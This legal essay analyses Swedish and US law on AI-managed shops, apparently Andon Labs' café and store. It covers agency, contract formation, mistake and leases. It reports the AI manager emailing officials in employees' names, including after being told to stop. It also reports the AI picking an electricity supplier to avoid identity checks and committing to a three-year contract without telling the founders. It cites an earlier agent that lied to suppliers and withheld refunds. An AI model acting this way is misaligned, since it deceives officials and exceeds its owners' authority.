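Stockholms stad's *Villkor vid användning av offentlig plats för uteserveringar* (2021) requires the holder of an outdoor seating permit to clear snow and ice for two metres around the seating and forbids them to store things there. Officials need an accurate drawing to judge whether the tables will fit. Mona's invented sketch was no use for that, but Willison reports that Mona's application eventually succeeded.

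Submitting the sketch was probably not a crime. Sweden punishes false statements to authorities mainly when a statute requires the applicant to make the statement under a formal assurance, such as "on honour and conscience". Gross carelessness can then be enough for an offence. A drawing attached to an ordinary permit application does not normally carry such an assurance. If the police had accepted the sketch, the operating company would have held a permit that didn't match the pavement, and would have had to move the tables.

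The emails to the alcohol licensing office are harder to excuse. Mona wrote to the office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human, according to PYMNTS. After someone told it to stop, it did the same in another colleague's name.

Several offences in the Swedish Criminal Code look relevant, but each has an element that is hard to establish here.

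| Offence | What it covers | Difficulty with the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful use of identity (chapter 4, section 6b) | Posing as another person and so causing that person harm or inconvenience | The colleagues may not have suffered any |
| Forgery (chapter 14, section 1) | Making a false document in someone else's name, with a risk that others rely on it as evidence | An ordinary email rarely identifies its sender reliably enough to count as a document |
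| False certification (chapter 15, section 11) | Giving a false identity in a document, with the same risk | The same problem with ordinary email |
| Fraud (chapter 9, section 1) | Deceiving someone into an act that brings a gain to one side and a loss to the other | The licensing office lost no money |

Unlawful use of identity is the closest fit, since a colleague who had to explain the emails to an official might well count as inconvenienced. But all four offences require human intent. A person who told the agent to write as a colleague would be as guilty as if they had typed the email, but nothing in PYMNTS's account indicates that anyone gave that instruction.

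The second email is harder to defend than the first, because by then at least one human knew what Mona, the AI manager, had done. Under Swedish law, a person who realises that something may well happen and is indifferent to whether it does can be found guilty of doing it intentionally. Telling Mona to stop is evidence against indifference. If staff had seen two such emails and still let Mona write to officials unchecked, a third would be much harder to defend.

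Telling Mona to stop was also a weak precaution. Mona may have lost the instruction or applied it only to the first colleague. A filter that held back any email signed with an employee's name would have worked in both cases. Andon Labs had some warning that an AI manager might deceive outsiders to get a result. Daily Sabah reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an AI agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. That agent ran on a different company's model, so its behaviour was not a precise guide to Mona's.

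The company probably faces no corporate fine for these emails, because such a fine requires an offence. Data protection law could still apply, since an employee's name is personal data, which a company must handle fairly and accurately. In the *Deutsche Wohnen* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company for an intentional or careless breach without identifying the person who committed it. A reprimand seems more likely than a fine for two emails.

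### The alcohol licence

The emails could do more damage to the licence application. Under chapter 8 of the Alcohol Act, an applicant must show that its personal and financial circumstances make it suitable to serve alcohol, and that it will follow the law. If the applicant is a company, the municipality examines the people with significant influence over it, such as directors and major owners. The municipality doesn't have to prove a crime, and it could reasonably ask whether a company that twice wrote to it under false names controls its own correspondence. A prompt explanation and a working filter would probably satisfy the municipality, though perhaps not after a third such email.

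The Act also requires a responsible person, at least 20 years old, to be present whenever the place serves alcohol. An AI manager could choose the wine and plan the shifts, but a person there has to notice when a customer has had too much to drink.

After granting a licence, the municipality can issue a reminder to a holder that breaks the rules or no longer meets the original requirements, and a warning if the breach is serious or repeated, as Kammarrätten i Stockholm's *Mål nr 7402-24* sets out. That case also concerned an application to serve until 3 a.m., which the city had refused. Losing its late hours could cost a small bar more than many fines would.

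### A company without members

American law may offer a way to leave humans out. A Californian corporation needs human directors, much like a Swedish company, but a limited liability company (LLC) needs no board. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management more or less as they like in a contract known as the operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that this freedom lets software control a company. A human sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a given program decides, and then withdraws. The LLC still exists and can own property and make contracts, but no human is left to tell it what to do. The software would not become a legal person itself, but it would act through the LLC, which is one.

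But many state statutes, including California's, dissolve an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern responds that an operating agreement can override many of the statutory rules, perhaps including this one. Alternatively, two LLCs could own each other, so that each always has a member without needing a human one.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, rejected the argument in 2018. Courts have good reason to side with him on its simplest version. The 90 days seem meant for finding a new member or winding up the company. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so it is odd for it to govern a company that has no members. The version with two companies that own each other is harder to dismiss on the wording alone, though a judge might well see it as a sham.

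Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument the same year and found it alarming. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registrations and often do not know who controls the companies they register. The last point became stronger in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal duty to report their beneficial owners.

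For an ordinary shop, the practical obstacles may matter more than the theory. A bank will want to identify a human before it opens an account, and a landlord will often want one to guarantee the rent. Supplying a memberless LLC would also be risky for a bakery, which could claim against the company's assets but would have no owner or director to pursue if they ran out. A foreign company that trades in Sweden through a branch must appoint a human managing director for it, so the LLC would need one to open a café in Stockholm this way.

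## Whether software can be an agent in law

When a human shop manager emails a bakery to order forty loaves, agency law treats the order as the company's. The company is the principal, the manager is the agent who acts for it, and the bakery is the outsider who deals with the agent. Mona and Luna do the same job and send the same kind of email, and the software industry calls such programs "agents". But American agency law, as usually stated, does not recognise software as an agent, and scholars disagree about what should follow from that.

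### How agency works between people

American agency law comes mostly from court decisions. The standard summary is the Restatement, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, though it is not a statute. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal shows that it wants someone to act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees. The agent then owes fiduciary duties, meaning it must put the principal's interests before its own. A café manager who takes a secret commission from a wholesaler breaches these duties. The agent must also obey lawful instructions and stay within its authority.

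Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has said and done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although others charge $100 and $75. The boss said nothing about price, so the assistant probably had authority. A spending limit changes the answer. In a similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agent with a $100 limit spends $150 and has to pay the extra $50.

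Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. A company that gives someone the title of manager and pays the first ten invoices has encouraged that belief, and a secret spending limit will not undo it. If the company dismisses the manager, apparent authority lasts until outsiders have reason to know of the dismissal. The agent's own claims are not enough to create it. Luna's statement that it owns the San Francisco store is not evidence of its authority, though Andon Labs' decision to publish the statement might be.

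A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It may do so expressly, or by keeping the benefits while knowing the important facts. A café that knowingly sells the coffee from an unauthorised order has probably ratified the order.

If the principal is not liable on any of these grounds, the outsider can claim compensation from the agent, because someone who acts for another implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If apparent authority makes the principal liable, the principal can recover its loss from the agent. An agent who hides the principal's existence also becomes a party to the contract. In all these cases, a claim against the agent is useful only if the agent has money of its own.

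### Why the Restatement excludes software

Only a person can be a principal or an agent, and the Restatement defines a person as a human, an organisation, a government or any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Its official comment, quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, rules out software in either role and treats programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, much like animals and inanimate objects. Gabison and Xian add that AI agents cannot give the consent an agency relationship needs.

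The Restatement's test is whether the law lets something hold rights and owe duties, so better software cannot pass it without a change in the law. Powell argues that technology has moved on since the comment, which describes programs as they are "at present". The Restatement relied on an article from 2000 about machines that merely follow their programming, whereas newer systems handle situations that nobody planned for, as Mona did when it chose a cold plate over a fridge, a choice nobody had programmed. But the Restatement also excludes dogs, even though they can cope with the unexpected.

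The lack of consent is a limited objection to treating software as an agent. Kerr (1999) argued in *Spirits in a Material World* that disputes over electronic trade concern only the principal and the third party, so it hardly matters whether the device consented. This argument works well for apparent authority, which depends on the company's conduct and the supplier's belief. Actual authority is harder to apply to software because it depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and nobody knows exactly what that means for a language model.

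### An order for SEK 50,000

Suppose the operating company tells its AI manager to spend at most SEK 5,000 on any order. The AI manager emails a wholesaler an order for SEK 50,000 of coffee, more than the Stockholm café's sales in its first two weeks. The wholesaler doesn't know about the limit and delivers. If a human manager had done this, the company would probably have to pay, unless the size of the order should have made the wholesaler check. After paying, the company could claim SEK 45,000 from that manager.

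Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), come closest to treating the AI manager in the same way. They argue that artificial agents could be legal agents, and eventually legal persons. Under their approach, the limit restricts the AI manager's actual authority, so the wholesaler must rely on apparent authority. The company could recover the SEK 45,000 only if the AI manager were a legal person with money.

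In *Algorithmic Contracts*, Scholz (2018) proposes calling such programs "constructive agents", which have no legal personality but whose acts the law judges by agency rules. Scholz reasons that a company using a program it cannot predict has not really agreed to the particular contracts the program makes. Under agency law, the company is still bound if it authorised the contract or ratified it. The SEK 50,000 order breaks an express limit, so the wholesaler would need to show that the company had impliedly authorised it, or had accepted it afterwards by using the coffee.

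Scholz also doubts that a very broad goal, such as doing whatever serves the business, shows an intention to make any particular contract. Mona's brief to run the café profitably was about that broad, so nearly every order it placed would be in doubt. But Desai and Riedl explain that under ordinary agency law, a principal who gives an agent wide discretion must accept the agent's reasonable decisions, even those the principal later regrets. That is the better rule for a shop, because the company chose the vague instructions and the wholesaler never saw them.

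Other scholars think agency is the wrong starting point. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that bots follow their programming without exercising judgement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes this description among older views of software. Bellia thought that protecting people who reasonably rely on automated deals was a better reason to enforce them. On this view, the wholesaler would have a good case if it had reasonably relied on the order.

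In *Algorithms, Agreements, and Agency*, Bayern (2020) says most agency law "translates very poorly" to algorithms, which lack intent and legal personality. Bayern would ask what the parties had agreed about the program's output. If the company and the wholesaler had agreed by contract that only emailed orders up to SEK 5,000 count, this order would have no effect. If the contract covered every order from the AI manager's address, the company would owe the full amount.

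That solution works well when humans have made such a contract. But Mona opened the café's wholesale accounts itself, so it may also have made the contract that gives its orders legal effect. Hoffman (2026) objects to a similar theory, in which two humans agree to accept whatever a language model produces, because the theory assumes that all real cases fit that pattern. A court could instead infer the company's agreement from its conduct, for example if a human at the company had paid the wholesaler's earlier invoices, but that reasoning closely resembles apparent authority.

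Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, holds that agency law stops helping where a system is most autonomous. The spending limit is an easy case because 50,000 is clearly more than 5,000. Luna's decision to fill a shop with candles and books is harder to assess because its only instruction was to make a profit, which left little to compare the decision with. For choices like that, it may be more useful to ask whether the company supervised its software properly than whether the software exceeded its authority.

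Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong. In one of the article's examples, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website, which is similar to how Luna started. Kolt's approach raises questions about the coffee order, such as whether the company knew about it before the delivery arrived and whether the AI manager misread the limit, perhaps as SEK 5,000 per item. A human agent must tell the principal important facts, including the agent's own breaches of duty, but researchers cannot reliably establish what a language model "knows".

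Kolt also considers delegation, which matters here because Luna uses several subordinate AI agents. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Luna cannot bear that responsibility, so adding subagents gives the company more software to supervise without giving it anyone else to claim against.

Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for neglecting outsiders such as the wholesaler. They reject treating software as a legal agent, but use agency law as a list of problems that engineers should prevent. Software can be stricter than the law, because a seller's ordering system can refuse a purchase above a set amount and a program can report every order with little room to deviate. On this view, the company's mistake was to tell the AI manager about the limit without building it into the tools.

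A limit on the payment card would help, but it would not stop the agent from emailing an order for coffee on 30 days' credit. The company would also need to filter outgoing orders or tell its wholesalers about the limit. Desai and Riedl's argument works best for online shops with automated checkouts, and less well for a bakery that takes orders by email.

Riedl and Desai also want developers to make agents loyal to their users. They describe an AI agent that buys an item for $450 when another seller offers it for $425, because the agent's developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. The buyer may never learn about the cheaper offer. A café owner who licenses an AI manager should ask its developer whether it receives money from suppliers.

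### Swedish powers of attorney

In Sweden the main rules are in chapter 2 of the Contracts Act of 1915, which is still in force. A principal gives an agent a *fullmakt*, or power of attorney, and contracts the agent makes within its limits bind the principal directly. Swedish lawyers distinguish *behörighet*, the authority that outsiders can see, from *befogenhet*, what the principal has privately allowed. The SEK 5,000 limit is a matter of *befogenhet*.

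If a human manager has visible authority to buy coffee and ignores the private limit, section 11 normally protects the wholesaler, unless the wholesaler knew or should have known about the breach. But if the authority rests only on what the company told the manager, the company can rely on the limit even if the wholesaler had no reason to know of the breach. Section 25 requires someone who acts without the necessary authority to compensate the other party.

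A job can give someone that authority. Under section 10, a person whose position carries authority by law or custom may make the contracts that normally go with the position. This authority is called *ställningsfullmakt*. For example, a person behind a shop counter can usually sell the goods and take payment. The employee in San Francisco had to turn away two doctors, but if the employee had worked in Stockholm and taken their money anyway, the sale would probably have been valid.

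Neither kind of authority fits an AI manager easily. Section 10 describes someone who holds a position through employment or another agreement, and software can have neither. There is also no settled custom about what an AI manager may buy. The title of café manager has a familiar meaning in the trade, but one Stockholm café open since April is not enough to establish a custom for AI managers. Swedish law lets a child act as an agent because the principal takes on the obligation, so an agent need not be able to make contracts for itself. This doesn't show that software can be an agent, however, because a child is a person.

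A newer rule would be easier to extend to software because it depends on the principal's conduct, which is the same whether the representative is a human or a program. In 2014 the Supreme Court accepted that a principal may have to honour a contract if its own conduct gave the other side good reason to trust the representative, a form of authority known as *tillitsfullmakt*. A court could also decide the case without relying on agency, by treating Mona's email as the company's own statement. The Supreme Court does not seem to have chosen between these approaches for an AI manager, but the wholesaler would usually be paid under either.

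### What each label costs

Courts have mostly treated software as a tool, and American statutes on electronic agents let automated contracts take effect without making the program a legal person. If the AI manager is a tool, its order is the company's order, and it has no authority to exceed. The company then needs another rule, such as the law on mistakes, to escape a bad purchase. If the AI manager is an agent, the limit on its authority matters, but the wholesaler has no human agent to claim against when the AI exceeds it.

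| | A tool | An agent without personality | A legal person with assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the SEK 5,000 limit | None by itself | Limits actual authority | Limits actual authority |
| Whom the wholesaler can claim from if the company is not liable | Nobody, as a rule | Nobody, as a rule | The AI, up to its assets |
| Who repays the company's overspend | Nobody, unless the agent builder is liable | Nobody, unless the agent builder is liable | The AI, up to its assets |

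Whether the law treats the software as a tool or an agent matters less than one would expect from the dispute. Under either view, a wholesaler with no reason for suspicion should be paid, but one that had received the company's spending limit in writing should not be paid for an order above it, because the company had already said that larger orders were not valid. The difficult cases are orders so strange that the supplier should have asked about them. A company that wants to enforce its spending limit can avoid most of the problem by telling its suppliers what it is.

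If the company has no money, it matters that there is no human agent to sue. The café could not have paid a SEK 50,000 invoice from what it had left in June. Many human managers could not easily pay such a sum either, and Swedish employees seldom have to pay for carelessness at work. But the risk of being sued or dismissed gives a human manager a reason to double-check a large order, and it has no such effect on software.

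The agent builder is a legal person, so it could sometimes be the agent in law instead of the software. If the builder runs a client's purchasing under contract, it could be the client's agent, and the AI manager could be its tool. A US federal court has let a comparable argument proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software.

Companies tend to describe software in whichever way helps them. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* compares two cases in which the defendant argued that software was more than a tool. Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity to avoid liability for a discount the chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Canadian tribunal found this argument "remarkable" and rejected it. In Singapore, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine wanted the court to treat a trading program's knowledge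 as its user's knowledge, and it also lost.

### Making the AI a person

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing damage they cause. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. More than 150 experts opposed the status in an open letter the next year. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

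The best argument for making AI agents legal persons is that it could give creditors someone to claim against. Blycha and colleagues cite a proposal that each AI agent should either be tied to a responsible human or be made a legal person with assets to pay court judgments. They report that no AI system is a legal person yet. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise some organisations that software helps to run, but the legal person is the organisation, not the software.

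Making an AI a legal person with its own assets would protect a café's suppliers little more than a limited company already does. If Mona were a legal person and the owner gave it SEK 25,000, the wholesaler could collect at most that amount from it. An ordinary Swedish company needs the same amount of share capital and also has human directors who must act when the money runs low. Unless the law added similar duties, personhood would limit the owner's liability while giving the wholesaler less protection than a company does. Desai and Riedl also warn that personhood for software could weaken accountability.

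Punishment is also a problem, since a court cannot imprison a program, and fining it may not change its behaviour. A court could order the company to switch the program off, but it could do that without recognising the program as a person. Powell considers autonomy a moral reason to recognise AI systems as persons. If an AI system could suffer or had interests of its own, there would be a serious case for giving it some legal protection, but that would not show that it should be able to owe money to a business.

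In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's statute forbids public bodies to recognise AI as a person. Such bans may not stop software from controlling an LLC, because the company would still be the legal person. California has instead barred the kind of defence that Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a defendant there that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

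## Contracts an AI makes with suppliers and landlords

In its first two weeks, the café's AI manager sold to other businesses as well as buying from them. PYMNTS reports that a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, and that a customer paid $952 for 300 codes for one free coffee each. A human on the buyer's side agreed to each deal, but perhaps no human on the café's side knew until later.

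A contract can still form when an AI handles the deal, because courts in both Sweden and the United States usually judge agreement by how the recipient could reasonably understand a message, not by what the sender was privately thinking. Sales from a vending machine are valid even though the owner doesn't know about each one. The owner chose the drinks, set the prices and switched the machine on. Applying this reasoning to an AI manager extends it a long way, because the AI also chooses what to buy, from whom, at what price and for how long.

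### American statutes on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 American model law, takes effect only in states that pass it. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and California's version is in its Civil Code. Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. The official comments address the possibility of programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave courts free to extend the definition to them.

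Under the central rule, Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*). It also covers a program that deals with a human, as when Luna emails a maker of greeting cards. A contract requires intention, which, according to the official comment, comes from the programming and use of the machine. Ordinary contract law still decides the terms. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 with taxes and fees. Under Section 14, that purchase would be a contract, and the price alone would probably not undo it.

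Section 10 covers errors, but mostly helps the human on the other side. Suppose the card maker types 500 instead of 50 when dealing with Luna, and Luna's system offers no chance to correct it. The card maker can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning anything received, as long as they have not benefited from it. When the operating company's own program makes the error, Section 10 lets the company cancel only if the two sides had agreed on a security procedure, such as confirming every order above $1,000, and the supplier skipped it when following it would have revealed the error. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies.

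California law is fairly generous to a party that makes a contract by mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001), a newspaper had advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The state's Supreme Court let the dealer cancel even though the buyer had no reason to suspect an error, because enforcing the price would have been unconscionable and the dealer had not taken on the risk of the mistake. A company that knows its AI manager forgets earlier orders, and lets it keep ordering, has arguably taken on that risk.

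Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act leaves the test for attribution to other law. Under section 9 of UETA, a message is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any way. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agents. Luna's orders would easily meet this test because Andon Labs set Luna up and gave it a debit card, but orders that a stranger's bot placed in the store's name would not.

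### The United Nations texts

The UN's Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 has similar rules for business contracts between parties in different countries. Under Article 12, a court cannot reject a contract merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. Article 14 lets a human withdraw an input error made when dealing with such a system, on conditions close to those in UETA. Sweden is not a party to the convention, which was in force in 18 states in 2024, according to the UN's commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025).

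UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislation. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, whether or not that person knew about it. UNCITRAL's guide lists factors that may identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a bread order, the user would normally be the operating company. This would be less clear if an agent builder set the budget and instructions while the café's owner only collected the profits.

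A surprising result is no reason to deny attribution, but under article 8, an optional provision, the supplier cannot rely on an action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Suppose Mona orders another 6,000 napkins and the wholesaler guesses that something is wrong. Article 8 would not release Andon Labs, because its baristas keep a shelf of Mona's strange purchases and the company could hardly argue that it could not have expected another one. The better a company knows its AI manager's weaknesses, the less this rule protects it. That gives companies a reason to set limits on orders, but it also favours a supplier who knowingly exploits a customer's malfunctioning AI. The supplier might still lose under a general rule on good faith, which article 8 leaves intact.

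None of these texts binds a café and a bakery in Stockholm. Sweden has not enacted the Model Law, and UETA and E-SIGN are American. The convention could matter if the café bought from a supplier in Singapore under Singapore law, because Singapore is a party. A café and its wholesaler could also copy articles 7 and 8 into their own contract. The older UN convention on the international sale of goods binds Sweden and would cover napkins from a German wholesaler. However, it has no rule on software and leaves most questions of mistake to national law.

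### How Swedish law reaches a result without a statute

Swedish courts would start with the Contracts Act of 1915. If Mona emails the bakery to order forty loaves for tomorrow at the listed price, that is an offer, and a reply of "confirmed" creates a contract. If the bakery answers that it can supply only thirty, section 6 treats the reply as a refusal combined with a new offer, which Mona can accept or ignore. For such a purchase, the Act requires neither a signature nor that a human read the emails. A court still has to connect Mona's email to the company, either through rules on authority or by treating the email as the company's own statement.

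Under Section 32, a sender whose message differs from what they meant because of a slip of the pen or similar mistake is bound by it unless the recipient realised or should have realised the mistake. Suppose Mona lists 600 napkins in its purchasing plan but asks for 6,000 in its email. The plan is good evidence of a slip, and a wholesaler who knows how small the café is should probably have questioned the order.

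The order for 120 eggs is different because the email stated the number Mona had settled on. The error was about whether the kitchen could cook them. Swedish lawyers call this an error of motive, and the party that makes one is normally still bound by the contract. If the company could escape the contract because its founders never wanted eggs they couldn't cook, any foolish purchase by an employee would count as a mistaken declaration, and suppliers could never be sure of a sale.

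A second part of section 32 protects senders when a telegraph operator or a messenger with an oral message garbles the content, even if the recipient is innocent. An AI manager seems only a little like an unreliable messenger, because a messenger starts with somebody's message and no human had composed an egg order for Mona to pass on.

Section 36 lets a court adjust or set aside an unreasonable term in light of the contract's content, the circumstances when the parties made it, later events and anything else relevant. Courts apply it cautiously to contracts between businesses. It might help a small café that had agreed to a ruinous penalty clause, but not one that had paid the normal price for eggs it could not use, because that contract was fair.

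### Whose knowledge counts

When Mona makes a mistake, the outcome under section 32 depends on what the supplier knew, and the supplier is usually a human. The case is harder when the supplier makes the mistake and the AI manager profits from it. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute of this kind in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had largely designed. He had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, to apply when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off the data. The exchange's software automatically closed some customers' positions, and B2C2's program sold those customers ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

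Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 should be treated as having known this. The majority looked at what Boonen knew and intended between writing the program and the trades. He had not set the price to exploit other people's mistakes, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. The one dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

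The majority's test suits a program that does only what its author wrote. The trial judge had stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Nobody scripts a language model's decisions in this way, so there is no programmer like Boonen whose knowledge a court could examine. Suppose a wholesaler lists coffee at SEK 12 a kilo instead of SEK 120, and Mona orders 100 kilos. The model provider's engineers have never heard of the wholesaler. The agent builder wrote instructions about profit and friendliness, and the company's directors may never see the order. If only human knowledge counts, nobody knew about the mistake, and the company keeps the coffee at the mistaken price because it did not supervise its software.

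The programmer test has another weakness. If it counted the knowledge of the model's developers, the café's switch from Gemini to GPT 5.5 would have changed whose knowledge mattered, from Google's staff to OpenAI's, even though the café and its suppliers stayed the same.

A court could look at the text the AI manager produced while working. If the AI wrote that a supplier's price was obviously wrong and that it should order before anyone corrected the price, that text would be damaging evidence. But such notes do not reliably show why a model acted, and their absence proves little. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

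Swedish courts can mostly avoid deciding whose knowledge counts, because section 32 also covers mistakes that the recipient *should* have realised. A judge can ask what a careful buyer for a café would have noticed, such as a 90 per cent discount on coffee. This test is close to Mance's approach. It is the better rule for AI managers, because a company should not gain a legal advantage by removing the human who would have spotted the error. It also works when both sides use software.

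### The three-year electricity contract

Brooks confirms that Mona set up the café's electricity contract but gives no terms. The contract reportedly fixed the price for three years. Mona reportedly chose the supplier because it did not ask for BankID, which only a human could have supplied. She also reportedly did not tell the founders. These details are less well documented than the contract's existence, and the legal answer depends on their being right.

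The lack of a BankID check gives the company little help if it denies ordering the electricity, because its own software placed the order after the founders had told it to work out the operational details by itself. A supplier that skips identity checks does risk being unable to prove who its customer is, and the company would owe nothing under the contract if a prankster had used the café's name.

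The company's best argument is about the contract's length. A café needs electricity, but three years is a long commitment for an experiment with no announced end date. If a court applies the rules on authority, the supplier has to explain why it could trust Mona to make that commitment, when it may have had no earlier dealings with the company and no contact with a human there. A company that objected as soon as it found out would have a real chance of winning. If the court instead treats Mona's order as the company's own statement, the company can't use this argument, so the choice between the two approaches could decide the case.

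Delay would ruin the argument, because letting the contract run after a human has learned of its three-year term looks like approval. Using the electricity proves little by itself, since a Swedish customer who hasn't chosen a supplier still gets power from one the grid company assigns and has to pay for it. If Mona also pays the invoices, that human might not learn of the term for months, but a court may not excuse a company whose own arrangements kept its staff from knowing.

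The remaining ways out are weaker.

| Escape route | What the company must show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake (section 32) | The contract differs from what Mona meant, and the supplier should have noticed | Mona apparently chose the fixed price, which is an ordinary product |
| Fraud (section 30) | The supplier deceived Mona, or should have realised that someone else had | No account suggests this |
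| Failed assumption | The supplier could see that the deal depended on an assumption, such as the café staying open, and should bear the risk | Customers normally bear the risk that their own business closes |
| Unfair term (section 36) | A term is unreasonable | Three years at a fixed price is a normal business contract |
| Cancellation within 14 days | The buyer is a consumer | The company is a business |

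The company could also pay to leave. When a household or small enterprise ends a fixed-price contract early, the EU's 2019 electricity directive caps the exit fee at the supplier's direct economic loss, which the supplier has to prove. Suppose the café uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year at a fixed SEK 0.80 each and wants to leave with 30 months remaining. If the supplier can resell that electricity for only SEK 0.60, it loses SEK 0.20 on each of 50,000 kilowatt-hours, or SEK 10,000. If the market price has risen above SEK 0.80, the supplier loses nothing on the resale, but the café may prefer to keep the contract.

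A California court would probably reach the same result for different reasons. In California, a contract that cannot be performed within a year generally needs a signed record. Swedish law has no such rule for electricity contracts. UETA accepts an electronic signature if a person adopts it intending to sign, and a name at the end of an email can be enough. The supplier would argue that the company showed this intention by deploying Luna.

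The reported reason for choosing this supplier should worry other owners, because an AI manager that treats identity checks as obstacles will tend to pick suppliers without them, even at higher prices.

### Leases

Humans signed the leases for both shops. Swedish law requires a written lease only if the landlord or tenant asks for one, so an AI manager could in principle rent a café by email. California requires a signed record for a lease of more than a year, such as the San Francisco store's three-year lease, but the signature can be electronic.

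A landlord risks more by letting to a tenant it cannot identify than a bakery does by supplying one, so it will usually insist that a human sign the lease. Most of the risk then comes after signing. An AI manager that deals with the landlord, as Mona did at the café, might accept a higher rent or shorter opening hours by email, and that email could change the lease. A clause making changes valid only if a named director signs them would make this much less likely.

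Missing a contract deadline can also be expensive. In Sweden, a commercial lease that runs for more than nine months normally continues unless one side gives notice at least nine months before the end date. If an AI manager missed that deadline, the company could have to keep paying for premises it no longer wanted. At the San Francisco rent of $7,500 a month, an extra year would cost $90,000, far more than all the napkins and gloves cost.

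### Ten orders and an emergency

Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. All ten may have been valid. Splitting one purchase into ten is wasteful, but it doesn't show that the café didn't want the goods. If Mona had forgotten the earlier orders and bought the same gloves again, that would still be a mistake of motive. A supplier that received two identical orders an hour apart should still check whether the second was intended, and a court might not let it profit from a duplicate it had recognised. Under section 33, a party cannot rely on a contract if doing so would be dishonourable given what it must have known when the contract was made. By the tenth order, though, the supplier could reasonably conclude that this customer orders often.

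Whether one of Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails cancels an order depends largely on whether it arrives before the supplier reads the order. Under section 7 of the Contracts Act, if Mona orders 3,000 gloves at 9:00 and the supplier reads the order at 9:30, a cancellation arriving at 9:20 is in time but one arriving at 9:40 is too late. If the supplier's software processes orders within seconds, the company may have almost no time to cancel, though Swedish courts do not appear to have decided when a machine has "read" an order.

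Section 39 can soften this for genuine slips, because in special circumstances a court may consider what the supplier learned after reading the order but before acting on it. If the gloves were still on the shelf at 9:40, an email explaining that Mona had meant 300 could release the company from the mistaken order. An email that just says "EMERGENCY, cancel" sounds like a change of mind, which section 32 does not cover.

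The Sale of Goods Act of 1990 then governs a late cancellation. A seller of ordinary stock, such as gloves, may insist on the sale. If the seller has to make or obtain the goods specially, it normally has to stop work and claim its loss instead. Suppose a café cancels a SEK 1,500 cake with its logo on it after the bakery has spent SEK 400 of the SEK 900 needed to make it. The bakery can claim the SEK 400 plus its lost profit of SEK 600, so cancelling saves the café SEK 500.

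Suppliers often let customers cancel anyway to keep their business. This is legally risky for the supplier, because a practice between the parties can override the Act's default rules. After a supplier has cancelled five orders without charge, the company may argue that free cancellation has become part of their arrangement. The supplier can avoid this by stating that each cancellation is an exception, or by charging a fee for changes. The company could hold Mona's orders for an hour and combine them before sending them, which would also have reduced the delivery fees.

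### Lies about competitors' prices

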